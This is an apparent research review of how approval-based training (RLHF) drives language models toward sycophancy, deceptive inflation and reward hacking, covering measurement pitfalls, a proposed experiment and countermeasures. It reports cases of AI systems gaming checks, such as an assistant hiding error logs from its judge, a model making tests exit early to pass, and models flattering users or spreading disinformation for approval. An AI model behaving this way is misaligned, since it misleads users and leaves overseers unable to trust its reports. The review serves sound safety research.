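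Yao and colleagues show why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure a model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the user's suggestion, and how much the suggestion lowers that lead. Suppose an older model has a lead of 2 and the suggestion lowers it by 3, so the model switches. A newer model has a lead of 6 and the suggestion lowers it by 4, so it keeps its answer. The newer model changes its answer less often even though the user influences it more. In the models Yao and colleagues tested, training after the base stage made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. A larger lead makes a model harder to move from its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

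The measured rate of sycophancy also depends on when the user makes the suggestion. When the researchers put a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is X") before the question, the trained models adopted it on 12 to 52% of the questions they otherwise got right. When the same sentence came after the model had answered, the range was 61 to 100%. A developer could report either range as its model's rate of sycophancy.

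A standing instruction can change a model's sycophancy more than a new generation of training does. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight versions of Google's Gemini 350 prompts designed to invite agreement and scored the answers for sycophancy from 1 to 5. An instruction to put truth ahead of agreement cut the average from 2.21 to 1.16. That 1.05-point drop is larger than the 0.74-point difference between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 without the instruction. An outsider who saw only the product could easily mistake the effect of a new instruction for an improvement in training.

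Memory adds to the difficulty because an assistant that remembers a user has more clues about what that user wants to hear. Mowshowitz expects memory to make sycophancy more effective for this reason. *From Preference Data to Personalization* gave every model the same earlier conversation and the same question, so differences in remembered history could not affect the comparison.

Users also change. After the April update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That shift could lead to more complaints about flattery even if the model had stayed the same. Tests of sycophancy also give conflicting results. One that counts how often models give in to factual rebuttals ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of a user's self-image, ranked Gemini as the least.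 A trend line that switches tests halfway through is therefore useless.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Researchers ran into similar problems in 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions. The first edition of the paper reported a large loss of accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime, based on a test of 500 numbers that were all prime.

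The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) by testing 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version was checking for factors. The model's usual answer had changed, and this looked like a loss of ability on a test in which every question had the same correct answer.

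Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March result seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since a model that called everything prime would score 50%. The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could spot many of these easier cases.

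Much of the remaining decline came from how GPT-4 responded to the prompt. The researchers had asked it to reason step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt. They add that a change in behaviour can still cause users serious problems, because prompts and software that used to work may stop working. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

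Researchers can easily make the same mistake when testing for sycophancy. If a test contains only false claims by users, an assistant that contradicts everyone gets a perfect score, just as a model that called every number prime would have on the 2023 test. A good test also needs cases in which the user is right, which is why Yao and colleagues suggested the correct answer as often as a wrong one. Even if GPT-4 had really declined, Chen and colleagues could not have identified the cause, because they could see only its answers and not how OpenAI had changed its training.

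### Is sycophancy rising or falling?

In the broadest comparison so far, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and scored how strongly the replies favoured the user's initial leaning. Using identical messages removes several of the confounders, but a first reply can't show whether an assistant gives in after a long argument.

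In Keough's tests, Gemini became more sycophantic and then recovered. Without protective instructions, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell. Across all conditions, the best version of Gemini 3.0 scored 1.42, almost the same as the 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, the judge was a Gemini 3.0 model, and it gave its own answers the lowest average. A Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, mostly agreed with its verdicts, but the five people who checked them included Keough and members of his family. Even if the scores are accurate, the pattern could mean either that Google made a one-off mistake or that it found a way to offset a pressure that is still there.

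*R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of developers' announcements, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, and that OpenAI announced substantial improvements in GPT-5. These are second-hand reports of the companies' own measurements, and even a large relative reduction doesn't show how often sycophancy still occurs.

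Sycophancy seems to have stayed flat or fallen since early 2025, with at least two setbacks. The evidence is thin, though, and none of these comparisons includes models from the second half of 2026. The trend counts against the claim that each release must be more sycophantic than the last. It does not show that user approval has stopped pushing assistants towards agreement, because developers now work against that pressure. OpenAI, for example, added tests for sycophancy to its launch process after the April failure.

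### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could avoid most of these confounders by training copies of one base policy on two different signals. Raters would compare pairs of answers and choose one immediately, as they do now, then choose again after learning how each answer had turned out. For a program, they would see the results of a full set of tests, and for advice about a purchase, the product's real specifications. For personal advice, they would choose again a month later. One arm would train on the first choices and the other on the second. The same people would judge the same tasks for both arms, without knowing which arm an answer came from.

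Each arm would go through five rounds, with an equal number of new judgements on its latest answers and the same optimisation strength. Both would keep all their past judgements, since the earlier experiments on iterated RLHF suggest that discarding them can itself cause harm. The researchers would also compare the arms at equal KL divergence, in case one signal moves the policy further than the other. After the fifth round, the arms would swap signals for two more rounds. If immediate approval was causing the harm, quality should then start to recover in the first arm and deteriorate in the second.

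The researchers would have to choose their quality measures before training began and keep them out of the reward. They would use hidden tests and known facts to assess tasks with checkable answers, and experts with plenty of time to assess the rest. The sycophancy test would include both users who are right and users who are wrong, and would compare answers in which the models had equal confidence. For personal advice, the researchers could add *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire on which people gave a highly sycophantic chatbot higher scores than a less sycophantic one. Chatbots that people found empathic also tended to score higher, so a high score alone wouldn't show low quality.

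One training run per arm would not be enough, because two runs with identical settings can produce different results. If quality varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points with 80% power takes about seven runs per arm, no matter how many answers each run produces. With two arms and seven rounds per run, that makes 98 rounds of training, which is affordable only with fairly small models. Running each arm at two optimisation strengths would also show whether the effect grows with stronger training, but would double the cost.

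The comparison after five rounds could come out in several ways:

| Quality with immediate choices | Quality with revised choices | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls below the base policy | Rises | Training on immediate approval lowers quality |
| Rises a little | Rises more | Approval training helps, but a better signal would help more |
| Falls | Falls just as much | Repeated training does damage with either signal |
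| Rises | Rises just as much | Immediate approval is a good enough signal for these tasks |

The last result would mean little if the raters rarely changed their minds. If they revised only 2% of their choices, the two arms would have almost the same training data, and even a serious judgement gap on rare tasks would be hard to detect. Before training any model, researchers could measure how often raters revise their choices, and then select tasks where they do so often enough to matter.

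## What makes the decline worse, and what holds it off?

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran a small version of the experiment in which one model learns from raters' immediate choices and another from choices they make after learning the outcome. They used a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, and the timing of the ratings greatly affected what shoppers ended up with. The harm from approval training may also depend on what the judge can see, who the judge is, how developers compete and how capable the model is. The evidence ranges from experiments with human participants to conjecture, and every countermeasure has a drawback.

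### Ratings that come before the outcome

Each shopper in the simulation had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The assistant could see the full specifications, but the shopper had to ask for them. A language model with 70 billion parameters played the shoppers and chose the better of two conversations. In one condition it chose straight away, and in the other it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues trained assistants with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 of these comparisons per task.

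Each outcome received a score for its utility to the shopper. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a shopper who spends $1,000 on a suitable television when the cheapest one costs $800 scores 0.8.

When the smaller assistant learned from immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell steadily and ended below zero. Both rose when it learned from ratings given after the outcome. Two hundred people then tried two versions of the larger assistant, rating it once before and once after they learned whether their purchase was suitable.

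| Ratings used in training | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants, even though customers of the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. The purchases were imaginary and the assistants' replies were prepared in advance, but real people gave the ratings in the table, so this is some of the best evidence on any of these conditions.

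An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the assistant can raise that expectation by making things up. Once the shopper knows the outcome, a false promise no longer raises the rating. Instead of waiting for real outcomes, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what the shopper would do and what would follow, without letting the assistant's claims affect the simulated facts. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation doesn't reward the assistant for misleading shoppers, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. But an assistant could learn to steer people towards products whose outcomes the simulator overrates.

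Outcomes are easy to simulate when the answer is on a specification sheet. For advice about a marriage, a developer would need a trustworthy forecast or have to wait a long time, and many users would never come back to give a second rating. Later ratings are also unfairly low when good advice turns out badly through bad luck. People often learn only about the option they took. In the study, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they would not have known to give a lower rating to an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase.

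### Work that the judge cannot see

A later rating doesn't help if the judge never discovers what the assistant did. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it drew on. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF learns when the judge sees only part of the work. They assume the judge guesses what happened from the visible part and prefers the work that seems better on that guess. Under that assumption, RLHF rewards work for how good it looks to the judge.

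For any policy,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation,

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the judge rates the work too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy increases both the judge's overestimation and its own apparent value. In overjustification, the policy reduces the judge's underestimation but also lowers the true value of the work.

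They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, at least one of these failures must occur. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than a truly best policy that doesn't look best. By the equation, its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger, so it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the judge.

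In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both failures with a child told to clean the house. The child commits deceptive inflation if he sweeps the dirt under the couch, and overjustifies if he takes a detour through the living room so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him carrying the broom.

Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software while the judge reads only a log. In an illustration with invented numbers, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user doesn't know to repair it. If the assistant hides the error messages, a failure leaves the log empty. The judge thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never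 tried, which would be worth 0. The judge therefore values an empty log at −1.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with a normal log | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −1.0 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors, because hiding them raises its reward unless the judge thinks there is at least an 80% chance that an empty log conceals a failure.

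A more suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. Suppose another program installs silently when it succeeds, so an empty log may mean success, worth 6, or no attempt, worth 0. A judge who considers these equally likely values the empty log at 3. The assistant can prove its success with a long, detailed log, but having to read it takes away 1 point, leaving 5. Since 5 is more than 3, RLHF trains the assistant to produce the long log, even though the user would be better off without it.

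Lang and colleagues trained policies in toy versions of both situations, and the behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. The closest evidence of deceptive inflation in language models comes from Wen and colleagues' evaluators and from the hidden booking errors in Williams and Carroll's simulation. Overjustification in real assistants is still a conjecture, though some of the long answers that raters like may be examples of it.

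The most direct remedy is to show the judge more, which takes time and money. Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the judge could see and believed. This produced the best policy in three of four toy cases, none of which ordinary RLHF had solved, although they attributed one of those three successes to luck. The method can fail because some information never reaches the judge. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, the algorithm can't learn from any number of comparisons that the user minds the suppression. The method also requires a model of each judge's beliefs. Small mistakes in that model do little harm when the judge's choices contain enough information, but may matter when they don't.

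### Raters who wrote the question themselves

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A user whose prompt reflects a misconception believes it, but an independent rater may not.

Suppose that 20% of people hold a particular false belief. Those who hold it prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. Independent raters then choose agreement in 40% of comparisons, while people who wrote prompts expressing the belief choose it in 80%. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, training at η = 1 cuts agreement to 14% with independent raters but raises it to 50% with the authors. (These figures are also invented.)

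Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and the existing evidence is indirect. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who rate answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the raters in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment did. That fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in other ways. Researchers could test it directly and fairly cheaply by asking people to write prompts, then having both those people and strangers choose between the same pairs of answers.

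Independent ratings would also lose information, because a stranger can only guess whether an answer fixed a broken spreadsheet, while the person who wrote the prompt knows. A sensible compromise might be to trust prompt writers about whether an answer worked and independent raters about whether a belief is true, but that requires sorting the prompts correctly, and many contain both kinds of question.

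### Competing for an audience

Developers and their customers may also face pressure to please people more than their rivals do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people, each with a short biography, chose between two messages, and the models learned to imitate the one the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

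GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages per task for several kinds of misconduct. The table shows how often it found them before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
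| Social media disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou mostly emphasise relative changes, which make some small differences seem large. Qwen's 40% increase in misrepresentation, for instance, is a rise from about 9 pitches to 13. Its social media disinformation rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49, but Llama's fell on the same task. Some of the headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3-point sales gain came from Llama trained without text feedback, and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained with it.

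The results were less worrying with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, by 19% and 18% in relative terms, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How much a model misbehaves therefore seems to depend a good deal on the audience whose approval it is trained on.

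Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But GPT-4o found that only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3%, so almost all of the trained model's advantage must have come from something other than detected deception. This weakens the idea that a model has to become less honest to win people over.

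El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", in which honest firms must copy dishonest ones or lose customers. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because every model was trained to win a choice between two messages and none was trained to seek approval without a rival. Also, no simulated customer discovered a seller's lie and switched to another seller.

A developer could check messages for misconduct during training and reject the bad ones. El and Zou point out that such checks cover only the misconduct their designers thought of. The models in the experiment were also instructed to stay truthful, but they still made some false claims. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election messages, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

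### Winning on a public leaderboard

AI developers compete for visitors' approval on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' choices between anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many private versions there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest.

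Publishing the best of many scores is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high by luck. When the versions differ, the advantage grows because selection also finds the one that visitors like best. For example, two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

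Developers can also train on the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
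|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any gain in tested knowledge, which shows that a model can climb a leaderboard by specialising in its questions. This isn't evidence that the answers got worse, because MMLU scores barely fell and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the model got better at answering the open questions that Arena visitors ask. The extra training also taught the model to imitate examples, not to optimise for visitors' votes.

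Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Developers would lose some free testing, and their embarrassing results would become public. These rules would make scores more trustworthy but would not close the judgement gap, because a developer that releases whichever version wins the most votes is still selecting for approval.

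### More capable models

A more capable model may be better at finding whatever its judge overrates. In a 2022 study of nine faulty signals, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents often earned higher scores while doing worse at the real task, and that the decline was sometimes abrupt.

Tests on language models are less consistent. Policy size hardly mattered with some judges in the experiments on overoptimisation, while larger policies peaked earlier with others. Shapira and colleagues say that sycophancy tends to rise with model size, but the largest GPT-4.1 model was the hardest of its family to persuade to change its answer.

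The evidence may be mixed because capability improves honest answers as well as flawed ones. In the example where 1% of answers are flawed but highly approved, quality peaks at 0.80 with 11 draws. If a more capable model produces convincing fabrications twice as often, quality peaks at only about 0.57, with 7 draws. If that model's ordinary answers are also half a point better, the peak rises to about 1.01 but comes at 6 draws. The more capable model is then better to use, but a developer has to stop training it earlier.

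Developers can respond by making the judge more capable too, such as by using a larger reward model. This takes more computing power, and it helps only with mistakes a better judge would detect. A larger model trained to predict what people like may simply predict their mistaken judgements more accurately.

### Several reward models instead of one

Combining several reward models is a way to make scoring more reliable with fewer resources. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. Because the copies make somewhat different mistakes, an answer that exploits an error in one may get an ordinary score from the others.

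Coste and colleagues compared the average of the five scores with the lowest score and with

average − λ × variance,

which penalises disagreement by an amount that λ controls. Suppose that a flawed answer scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, while a sound answer scores 4.5 from every model. The flawed answer wins on the average, by 5 to 4.5. It loses on the lowest score, by 4 to 4.5. Its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 3, and it loses there too.

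The tests used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In some of them, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, neither the lowest score nor the penalised score led to any overoptimisation. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The plain average did nearly as well with clean labels but still led to overoptimisation with noisy ones.

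Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score. Five reward models take more computing power to train and run than one, but all five start from the same pretrained model, so the compute-heavy pretraining happens only once.

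The shared starting point and data are also the method's main weakness. If all five models score the same answer too high by the same amount, their scores don't differ and the penalty is zero. This happens when there is a judgement gap. If labellers prefer the false answer about lightning, all five models learn to score it above the true one, and the combined score looks certain. Like other experiments with a gold reward model, these couldn't test that case.

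### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction aimed only at sycophancy. When a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses it. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base policy's level is

λ = max{0, (1/η) × log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the averages of e^(η × reward) among the base policy's agreeing answers and its corrections. In the example where agreement earned 0.5 more reward and training at η = 2 doubled the agreement rate from 20% to 40%, m₁ is e and m₀ is 1. The penalty is therefore ½ × log e = 0.5. It cancels agreement's lead exactly, and the rate stays at 20%.

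The corrected policy is provably the closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF solution among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the base policy does. The penalty doesn't change how agreeing answers rank against each other, or how corrections rank against each other, so training can still improve the clarity and usefulness of both. But it doesn't remove sycophancy that the base policy already had.

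Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. This penalty can leave increases on some prompts completely uncorrected. In the earlier example with mixed prompts, agreement doubled on a third of them at η = 2, but the average stayed just below 20%, so the required penalty would be zero.

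The developer also has to recognise which beliefs are false and when the assistant is agreeing with them. An assistant can endorse a belief without stating it, for instance by mentioning only the evidence for it. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the assistant to agree in ways the detector misses. Mistakenly penalising agreement with true beliefs would make the assistant contrary.

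Shapira and colleagues describe their correction as theoretical and did not train a model with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-n selection less sycophantic. That supports the general approach, but best-of-n only chooses between finished answers, while full training gives a model many more chances to learn sycophancy that the measure doesn't detect.

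### Rewards that a program checks

For some tasks, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check instead of answers that people approve of. A program can run tests on code, compare a sum with the known result or verify each step of a formal proof. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct answers did make them more common. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a check still rewards wrong answers, the cause is its design rather than human preferences.

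A complete check is hard to design, though, and wrong programs could easily pass the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model training on programming tasks had learned to make the test program exit early, which counted as a pass. *Rubric Dropout* used a looser check than a program running tests, a language model applying marking criteria, and the model being trained also learned to satisfy the criteria without doing what they were meant to measure.

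Developers can hide some of the tests, change them regularly and stop the model from altering the program that runs them. This takes skilled work, and a hidden test stops being independent once developers repeatedly use its results to choose between models.

Many requests can't be checked automatically. For example, no program can decide whether someone should apologise to a friend or how much comfort a grieving person needs. Users also seem most likely to reward agreement on these kinds of requests, so automatic checks are least available where the judgement gap may be widest.

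Honesty learned on checkable tasks might carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Liang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter assistant only on shopping, then tested it on unrelated questions from a benchmark called TrustLLM. With ratings given after the outcome, the average score on tests of false or invented claims rose from 0.44 to 0.50, and a measure of sycophancy fell from 0.685 to 0.667. With immediate ratings, the average score slipped to 0.43 and sycophancy rose to 0.700. The changes in sycophancy are consistent with honesty carrying over, but they are small and could easily be chance.

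The table sets each condition beside the gap it affects, the strength of the evidence and the most promising countermeasure.

| Condition | Gap affected | Evidence that it makes things worse | Countermeasure and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings come before the outcome | Judgement gap | Good for shopping: simulated training and a test with 200 people | Rate after real or simulated outcomes; slow, or dependent on a good simulator |
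| The judge can't see the work | Judgement gap | A proof and toy experiments; overjustification in real assistants is conjecture | Show the judge more; expensive |
| Authors rate answers to their own prompts | Judgement gap | Conjecture, with indirect support | Independent raters; they know less about what the user needed |
| Competition for an audience | Judgement gap | Mixed results with simulated audiences; the race to the bottom is conjecture | Check for misconduct during training; misses unforeseen kinds |
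| Public leaderboards | Judgement gap, plus lucky scores | Good for inflated scores, weak for worse answers | Publish all scores and limit private tests; less free testing |
| A more capable policy | Both | Mixed | A stronger judge and earlier stopping; more computing power and independent tests |
| Reliance on one reward model | Model gap | Good in simulation | Several reward models and a small KL penalty; more computing power |
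| A reward that favours agreement | Either | Good for a minority of prompts | A penalty on agreement; needs a reliable detector and has not had a test in full training |
| An incomplete automatic check | Neither: the check itself differs from quality | Good for programs and marking criteria | Hidden and changing tests; skilled work, and impossible for many requests |
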